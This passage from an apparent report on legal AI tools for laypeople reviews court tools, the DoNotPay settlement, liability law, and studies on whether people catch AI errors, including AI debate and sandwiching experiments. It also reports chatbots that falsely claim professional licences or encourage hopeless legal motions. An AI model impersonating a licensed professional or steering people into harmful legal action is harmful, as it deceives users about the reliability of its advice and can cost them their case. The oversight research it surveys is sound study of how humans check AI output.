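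One possible remedy is to give the model a lawyer's list of what the document requires. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) tested this with GPT-4o in *In With the Old*. They wrote requirements for a letter to a landlord, a sale contract and an employment contract, then wrote five flawed drafts of each. For 14 of the 15 drafts, the model's questions covered everything that was missing. After the researchers answered them, the model produced a document that met the requirements in 10 of the 15 cases, and it invented no facts. It did worst on the employment contract, where it had to follow a template's exact wording and got only one of five right.

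A conventional form program would reproduce that template perfectly, but it would be less useful for the long stories that some forms require. Lauritsen and Westermann describe an online program for people seeking protection from domestic violence in Washington State. It asks detailed questions but gives users little help filling the empty box for their account of what happened. A chatbot could help them write that account while ordinary software fills in the rest. However, the researchers wrote all the drafts and answers themselves, so their test does not show whether a frightened person would answer the questions fully or notice a mistake in the finished account.

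### Users and complaints

Developers usually report how many people use their tools. LawHelp Interactive, the free American service that hosts the domestic violence program, has produced over a million sets of documents a year, according to Lauritsen and Westermann. The Tenant Power Toolkit had 6,757 users in its first 18 months. Ferrer and Appel estimate that between 7% and 11% of Los Angeles County tenants facing eviction used it, depending on the month. These numbers are impressive for a mostly volunteer project, but they do not show how many of these tenants kept their homes.

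Comparing users' court results with other tenants' would be misleading because about a third of users came from one local legal aid programme and so had already looked for help. Some legal aid offices also have a paralegal help the tenant with the questions. Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, proposes comparing how often people successfully complete and file a form with a guided interview and with a blank PDF. Glover works at a Suffolk University lab that builds guided interviews, but the comparison is fair for people who have no lawyer. It would still measure only filing, which is the first step towards winning.

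Utah has counted complaints about the services in its "regulatory sandbox", which lets approved businesses offer services that would otherwise break the rules on who may practise law. IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* reported early figures of over 3,000 services and two complaints about harm. Software delivered more than 550 of these services, with some involvement from lawyers.

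This is weaker evidence of safety than the title suggests, because a client has to notice harm before complaining about it. Even if the services had harmed 250 of the roughly 2,500 clients, the regulator would have received only two complaints if the other 248 hadn't realised or hadn't complained. Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists failing to exercise a legal right "through ignorance or bad advice" as a harm, and people who don't know they had a right are unlikely to report losing it. IAALS has since published more favourable interim evaluations, but a Utah court administrator pointed out that the court collects its data to regulate the businesses, not to study access to justice.

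### Online dispute resolution in Utah

Courts record how cases end, so court-run tools can provide better evidence. In September 2018 a court in West Valley City, Utah, began moving small claims to online dispute resolution, a website where both sides can negotiate by message at any hour. Most small claims in Utah are about debts, and most defendants used to lose by default because they didn't turn up. One official aim of the project was to reduce these defaults, according to the ADR Institute of Canada.

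The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) compared default rates in the two courts with enough data before and after the change.

| Cases | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|
| West Valley City, all | 43% | 59% |
| West Valley City, brought by businesses | 46% | 62% |
| West Valley City, brought by individuals | About 20% | About 20% |
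| Orem, all | 51% | 46% |

The increase in West Valley City was about 600 extra default judgments in two and a half years. Five payday lenders brought 83% of the cases there. Samantha Thompson, who had borrowed from one of them, told The Markup that she did not know the online system existed. The notice about it was in the middle of the third page of her court papers. It gave her 14 days to register, at a case-sensitive web address 55 characters long, or risk a default judgment. She missed the notice and ended up owing nearly $1,000, which the lender could take from her wages.

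In early data from the pilot, only 36% of defendants registered on the website, and half of those cases ended in a settlement or a voluntary dismissal, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. That is 18% of all cases, so an evaluation that looked only at people who used the website would have made it seem far more successful.

The design of the court papers probably caused some of the defaults. Butler, Mauet and colleagues tested the system with users for the state's courts in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (2020), and The Markup reports that people had great difficulty getting from the papers to the website. The researchers recommended a shorter address and a QR code, which the courts took a year and a half to add. Utah was the only place The Markup examined where failing to register could lead to an automatic default, while elsewhere the case went to an ordinary hearing.

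These are comparisons over time, and the later period includes roughly the first ten months of the pandemic, which may have affected both borrowers and lenders. Defaults fell slightly in Orem, so online dispute resolution does not always increase them. *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (National Center for State Courts, 2020) reported that most cases ended about five weeks sooner and needed fewer hearings. That is good for people who settle, but a court can also save time by entering judgment against people who never respond.

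### DoNotPay's untested robot lawyer

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could draft "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and small claims complaints, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It also offered to fight speeding and parking tickets. Gizmodo, citing the FTC's complaint, reported that DoNotPay's website displayed a glowing quotation that seemed to come from the Los Angeles Times but was from a site where high school students post their own articles.

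The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. It also alleged that two of the company's claims were false or misleading. According to the FTC's letters to people who commented on the case, DoNotPay had said that it could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only the owner's email address, and that a general subscription included certain features it lacked.

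DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless the company has enough evidence for the claim.

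The FTC's case was about unsupported advertising, so it isn't evidence of how often DoNotPay's documents were wrong or whether any customers lost cases because of them. Under a rule like the one in the order, a company could still sell the same untested documents as long as it made no comparison with lawyers, and customers would have just as much trouble judging them.

### Trials with real users

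No completed randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given laypeople a generative AI tool for their own legal problems and followed what happened to their cases. In the best-known field study of such tools, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim instead gave 91 legal aid staff access to paid AI tools for at least a month, and 90% said they had become more productive, as Law360 reported in March 2024. Some staff, chosen at random, also got extra training and support, and 88% of them reported benefits from AI, compared with 62% of those with ordinary access.

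That result suggests that support helps professionals use AI, but the study measured self-reported productivity, not the quality of their work. The professionals mostly used the tools for lower-risk tasks they knew how to check, such as summaries and first drafts. A tenant who uses the same tool has no training in checking its output and may be asking about something much riskier.

A trial in Los Angeles is the most likely to show whether online tools help tenants. In 2023 more than half of the county's tenants facing eviction failed to file an answer, and about a third of cases ended in default, according to Stanford University. Bernal and Caspi plan to include 20,000 cases and assign them to ten groups by the last digit of the case number. Depending on their group, tenants get either the court's current notice or a redesigned one, which may link to their case documents or to a tool for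 filing an answer online. Some groups also get text message reminders.

Bernal and Caspi will compare how many tenants file an answer, find a lawyer, lose by default or have their case dismissed, and how often the court issues an order allowing eviction. They will count everyone who was sent a notice, so they won't judge a website only by the people who reached it. They could also detect the kind of harm that occurred in Arizona. If the records allow, they will look at settlement terms and how much tenants had to pay.

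The trial should be able to detect an increase in filing from about 40% to 43%, but it could miss smaller effects on evictions. As a hypothetical example, if the filing link led an extra 5% of tenants to answer, and answering saved one in five of them from eviction, evictions would fall by only one percentage point. That would be hard to distinguish from chance with about 4,000 cases in each group. The planned outcomes also do not include whether tenants chose the right defences, so the trial will provide little evidence of how well they check their answers. The notices were due to go out from April to September 2026, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results.

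The Stanford team also plans to test an AI tool that asks people about their problem and refers them to suitable legal help. This could be valuable even if laypeople remain poor at spotting errors because, by the earlier arithmetic, weak checking can do some good when a lawyer redoes the rejected drafts. Another planned test will examine an AI-enabled platform for online dispute resolution, built with the American Arbitration Association and the company ODR.com. Given Utah's experience, the most important result to watch will be the number of defendants who never log in.

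### Who answers for bad advice

Lawyers can be held liable for bad advice, which gives them a reason to check it. Escher and colleagues note that people without a licence are generally not liable for legal malpractice, because they do not owe a lawyer's duty to the people they advise. States can fine or jail them for practising law, but that does not reopen a case the victim has lost.

Free tools often leave the user with the risk that something will go wrong. Tenant Power Toolkit's *Are you facing eviction or rent debt in California?* says that tenants who use its filing tool accept the risk that the court will receive their papers late or reject them. This is understandable, because the project runs largely on volunteers and might have to close if it took on that risk itself.

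The insurer Nippon Life brought the most prominent lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice. It sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, after Graciela Dela Torre settled her disability claim with the insurer and then pursued it with ChatGPT's help, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the court process.

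OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice but lacks the knowledge and intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. Kalish also points out that Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law against corporations selling legal services looks like a better fit. The case was still pending in October 2026.

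If Nippon won, AI companies would have a reason to stop chatbots from encouraging hopeless motions. The win would do less for a tenant whose chatbot missed a good defence, since a landlord who wins because of that mistake has no reason to sue. The tenant would have to discover the mistake and sue, probably after losing their home.

Some legislators want to give users a clearer right to sue. A New York bill would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, compares this to the existing crime of pretending to have a licence. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected in March that the wording covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess which information was lawful. According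 to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the state Senate amended the bill in May and in June sent it to its Rules Committee, where it is still pending.

A bill in Congress would ban chatbots from falsely claiming that they hold a professional licence or that a licensed person has checked their output, with damages of up to $5,000 per violation, according to congress.wiki. Tennessee has already passed a narrower law covering chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, not lawyers, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Rules about impersonation would help people who think they are dealing with a real lawyer, but not the many users who know they are talking to a chatbot and believe its advice anyway.

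Broader liability could lead companies to test their legal advice more thoroughly, or to stop giving it. Stopping is cheaper, and would leave a tenant with ten days to answer no better off than before chatbots existed. Legislators have also sometimes removed liability that courts had imposed. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, counted as practising law. Escher and colleagues recount that the state's legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. A disclaimer protects the seller, but in the Princeton experiment, warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in a chatbot's legal advice.

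## Which forms of AI assistance help people find errors

Designers have tried to help people find an AI's errors by giving them more than a warning that chatbots make mistakes, which does not help a tenant find one. They have added the AI's reasons, quotations from the documents, a map of the case, a list of possible faults, or a second AI that argues the other side. Few researchers have tested these aids on laypeople with legal problems, so much of the evidence comes from law students, people paid to take part online, and studies that use questions about science or medicine. The most useful tests report both how often people catch errors and how often they reject sound work, because help that only makes people more suspicious will increase both.

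### Scores and ratings

American courts were using pretrial risk scores, a simpler form of assistance, long before chatbots. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked laypeople online to make these predictions, and gave some of them a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. The score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

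A number on its own gives people almost nothing to check. Someone who sees a risk of "4 out of 6" can agree or disagree with it, but can't see which facts produced the 4 or whether one of them is wrong.

Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond risk scores. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in tasks that involved making a decision. Working together usually helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, the person usually made the result worse. As models improve, more laypeople with a legal question will be less accurate than the AI they are working with.

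Even experts can miss many of an AI's errors. *EduPanel*, a 2026 study of AI ratings of teaching videos, planted errors in the ratings and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was there. By the earlier formula, experts who check this well would improve on an AI that errs in 10% of cases if fewer than about a third of the answers they substitute are wrong. Experts would probably meet that standard, but laypeople might not.

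### An answer with reasons

A chatbot gives reasons for its answer, and the user can question them. Recchia and colleagues treat this as the baseline that more elaborate help should beat. In their first experiment, people with a chatbot scored 71%, slightly below the 75% the model scored alone. The 192 participants each answered four questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Telling some of them about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference.

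In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the model to contradict itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. A tenant could look for contradictions without legal training, but Recchia and colleagues point out that this won't expose a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

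Their second experiment gave people far more time. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer with reasons from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of questions the AI suggested researching, with the most important marked. This was a mild form of critique, in which an AI points out possible faults in its own work or another model's.

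The list of suggested questions did not help: people who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without any AI also averaged 73%, though the group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. A tenant who confirms that every case a chatbot cites exists could likewise become too confident in the rest of its answer.

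Critiques may help people find more errors if they show people where to look. *ExCritique* (2026) reports that participants found more faulty AI explanations with a visual interface than with a simpler tool. But the interface is meant for researchers and practitioners, who are better placed than laypeople to recognise a bad explanation.

These results are less encouraging than those of the first sandwiching experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people using a chatbot scored higher than either the chatbot alone or people working unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They think people may have succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't.

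A person can outscore a model without examining any of its reasoning by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and a model gets 70 right, including 21 of those 30. The person would score 30 + 49 = 79, nine points more than the model. This advantage disappears if the model also answers all 30 of those questions correctly.

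A tenant will keep some of this advantage on the facts of their own case, but not on the law.

### Arguments on both sides

A chatbot that recommends one answer leaves the user to think of the objections. It could instead show the arguments for and against each option, as Sekwenz and colleagues did for one group in the German experiment on reporting illegal posts. When the AI erred, it gave this group stronger arguments for the wrong provision. They still chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for people who saw a single wrong suggestion. The benefit was larger when the wrong provision nearly fit the post than when it was irrelevant.

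When the AI was right, people who saw both sides chose correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those who saw a single suggestion. That gap could be chance, but if it is real, showing both sides would beat a single suggestion only if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. Showing both sides would beat accepting whatever the AI favoured only if the AI were wrong more than about 20% of the time, which is barely below the 22% threshold for the single suggestion. People who saw both sides also took about half a minute longer per decision, which seems a small delay for a tenant whose home is at stake.

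Recchia and colleagues found something similar in their first experiment, where half the participants read an AI-written argument for each answer before talking to the chatbot. These participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether they were right.

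In 2018, Irving and colleagues developed this idea into an AI safety method called debate. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hope that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested AI debate on ten little-known topics in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other people talked to a single AI advocate that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and their accuracy barely changed (51% before, 49% after).

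*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate. When the lone advocate disagreed with what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among those with mainstream views.

Debate would help a chatbot user less than these experiments suggest, because their lone advocate was wrong half the time. If a chatbot is right about 90% of clear legal questions, a person who always accepts its answer will also be right on 90% of them. A score of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like debate than by consulting a modern model that could choose which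 answer to argue for.

Debate could still help people decide when to seek advice. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A tenant who hears both sides and remains unsure has a good reason to call legal aid. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question before voting did not improve accuracy further. A court could ask three staff members to vote on a difficult file, but few tenants could arrange such a vote.

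### Recommendations tied to quoted evidence

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues at Stanford, reports the most detailed test on real legal documents. The researchers built a tool called the Default Assistant for courts that review debt claims. When a company sues over a debt it has bought, a California court must check that the company has met certain requirements, even if the defendant doesn't respond. The researchers designed the tool so that reviewers could verify its recommendations. They cite earlier research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

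Suppose a company sues in March 2024 over a credit card debt. It has four years from the last payment to sue. The complaint dates the last payment to June 2020, but a statement on page 31 of the file dates it to January 2020. If the statement is right, the company sued about two months too late.

The Default Assistant would first split the claim into seven requirements, and each requirement into smaller questions. For the time limit, the questions are whether the complaint gives a date for the last payment, whether sworn evidence supports that date, and whether the company sued within four years. If any answer is no, the claim fails that requirement.

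The software converts each file, about 55 pages long on average, into text and stores it page by page. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to be relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out quotations and tables that bear on the question. Ordinary code searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find.

The model then makes a recommendation using the quotations that the search found in the file. It marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation with citations. A reviewer can click a citation to open the page with the passage highlighted, which in this example would show the January payment. The search prevents the model from quoting text that isn't in the file, but the model can still misunderstand a genuine quotation.

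Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students. A court attorney who specialises in these reviews helped design 80 minutes of training, which included real examples, practice cases and time for questions. The researchers then assigned the students at random to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

With the tool, the share of correct decisions rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%. Students' confidence rose by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance, so the tool did not clearly make them overconfident. These are averages, and the results differed widely between requirements. The table covers 217 case reviews in each group.

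| Requirement | Defects | Detection rate: unaided | Detection rate: assisted | Accuracy: unaided | Accuracy: assisted | Accuracy: tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 35 | 91% | 97% | 78% | 88% | 86% |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 75% | 67% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 19 | 58% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Balance of the debt | 17 | 82% | 76% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
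| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 56% | 56% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 96% | 99% | 98% |

Detection rose most for mismatched amounts. Assisted students caught 18 of 19, compared with 11 for the unaided group. But they also rejected more claims whose amounts did match, so their accuracy stayed at 90%. For address defects, assisted students caught 16 of 24, compared with 18 for the unaided group. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the tool helped people find these defects.

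Most of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms. Based on the published rates, unaided students missed 24 of the 105 defects and wrongly rejected sound requirements about 150 times. Assisted students missed 18 defects and made about 85 wrongful rejections. This reduction is useful because false alarms waste the court's time and delay valid claims. But reporting only the gain in accuracy could give the false impression that students became much better at finding hidden errors.

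Assisted students matched or beat the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they did not simply copy it. On payment dates, the tool alone was wrong about 30 times in 217, and assisted students were wrong about 25 times. They may have corrected five of the tool's mistakes and added none, or corrected 20 and added 15. Worledge and colleagues do not separately report what students did when the tool was wrong, so the study does not show how well students could oversee it.

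Other law students, supervised by a lawyer, wrote the answer key by majority vote, with three voting on each case. They agreed with one another 85% of the time on payment dates and 91% or more on everything else, so some of the apparent mistakes about payment dates may be reasonable disagreements.

### Time, training and checklists

Trained staff also miss errors when they are short of time. The same researchers audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted default judgment. Thirty-seven had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. Four had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. Another four had defects that should have barred judgment, such as missing essential evidence or a claim that was too old.

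In a separate sample of 100 requests for default judgment, six had defects of this most serious kind, but the court had rejected none of the 100 on any of the grounds the researchers checked. The court's attorneys know the rules far better than the students did, but may have as little as four minutes for each case. Without the AI tool, students with ten minutes and a checklist rejected 79% of the claims with such defects, and with the tool they rejected 86%. The comparison is rough because the students and attorneys worked under different conditions, but time and a checklist may have helped more than the AI did.

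A debtor with the same tool would probably do worse than these students. The students already knew what a complaint and a sworn declaration were, and a specialist had just taught them how such claims go wrong. The checklist also gave them the legal questions to ask. A debtor would start with a pile of papers and might not know that the date of the last payment mattered. Fewer than 9% of Californians sued over a debt respond, so most never get as far as checking the claim.

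However, some of the checklist would be easy to adapt. A debtor looking at a highlighted statement could probably answer "Does any page show that you last paid more than four years before the company sued?" They might also remember a payment that the company recorded incorrectly, which no law student could do.

### A map of the case

*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool on people with no legal training. The tool helps readers understand a court's judgment by presenting it in several ways, including a timeline and a diagram that connects the evidence to the ruling. A table lists each item of evidence, its purpose, whether the court accepted it, and why. Entries link to the relevant passages of the judgment.

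Sixteen people in China each read two 14-page theft judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in a tool called JudgmentLens, and answered five questions about each. With the tool, they finished in 10.4 minutes on average instead of 14.7, and reported less effort. They rated their own understanding at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the PDF. Their scores on the questions rose from 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

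The tool may have improved comprehension, and a larger study might confirm it, but the evidence that people felt they understood more is stronger than the evidence that they actually did. The study also measured understanding rather than error detection. The researchers had checked the tool's account of each case beforehand, so participants had no planted mistakes to find.

Participants then read a third judgment as a PDF with help from the chatbot DeepSeek. One struggled to think of questions, saying, "I did not know which points were important." A map of the case could help by showing readers what there is to ask about. Comparisons with the chatbot are rough because everyone used it last and on a different case. Participants rated the plain PDF easiest to verify, followed by JudgmentLens and then the chatbot. Yet 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently, presumably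 because its links saved them from searching the PDF.

### When checking is easier than doing

The Default Assistant saved students the most time when they had to search many pages for a particular fact. They spent about a third less time on payment dates and 31% less on addresses, but only 7% less on the debtor's agreement, which they could find in one place. That 7% difference could be due to chance. A student can need minutes to find a payment date in a 55-page file but only seconds to confirm that it is on page 31.

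Checking was easier than doing because the evidence was in the file, the question was narrow, and a reviewer could see the answer in a quoted passage. Much of what a tenant must check is not like this, as the table shows.

| What the tenant checks | Where the evidence is | What a quotation can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The rent stated on the form | The lease and the landlord's notice | Whether the figures match |
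| The deadline to answer | The court's instructions | The number of days, if the page is current |
| Whether the dangerous-home defence is available | Partly in the landlord's notice | Whether the notice is for unpaid rent, but not whether the tenant could pay the reduced rent |
| Whether the tenant reported the broken heater | Messages, or only the tenant's memory | Nothing, if the tenant phoned |
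| Whether to accept the landlord's offer | Mostly in other people's experience of this judge and landlord | The terms of the offer, but not whether it is a good one |
| Whether the AI left out a defence | Partly in the law and partly in facts nobody has written down | What one defence requires, but not that the list is complete |

A question that looks narrow can also require the reviewer to connect several facts. Students had the most trouble with the chain of ownership, where they had to connect a series of sales from one company to the next. They caught only five of nine defects there, with or without the tool. Even if each sale is quoted clearly, the reviewer must still notice that one company sold a debt it had never bought.

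### What a quotation cannot show

Omissions are harder to check because a quotation can show that a file contains something but not that it lacks something. If the Default Assistant quotes a sworn declaration, a reviewer can confirm it in seconds, but if it reports that the file has none, the reviewer must trust it or search all 55 pages.

A genuine quotation can also mislead if the reviewer doesn't see a relevant passage on another page. Suppose page 12 records a payment in June 2020, but page 40 shows that the bank returned it. If the tool retrieves only page 12, the reviewer will see a real quotation that supports the wrong date. Worledge and colleagues report that the tool rarely failed to retrieve relevant pages in the cases they used to develop it, but a reviewer cannot tell when it has. JudgmentLens shows the paragraphs around a quotation, but those would not include page 40.

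An AI arguing for the debtor might find page 40, because it would be looking for reasons to reject the claim. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023), in which debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A layperson with a long court file is in a similar position to that judge. This makes debate more promising for legal files than the results on general knowledge suggest, but debate would help only if the missing fact were in the file.

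The Default Assistant can detect some omissions because lawyers and court staff decided in advance what a valid claim must contain. If the checklist includes "Is there a sworn declaration?", a reviewer will look for one even if nothing in the file mentions it. The Tenant Power Toolkit similarly uses a lawyer-written list of defences. But each list covers only certain cases, and someone has to keep it up to date. Several judges at the court Worledge and colleagues studied are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, which would change what reviewers have to check. A tenant could ask a chatbot for a checklist, but would have trouble telling whether anything was missing.

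Some omitted facts aren't in the documents, so the software can't quote them and has to get them by questioning the user. For example, a tenant may have reported a broken heater by phone. If the software prompts the tenant with "Did you tell the landlord about any repairs, and how?", the tenant can mention the call without knowing why it matters.
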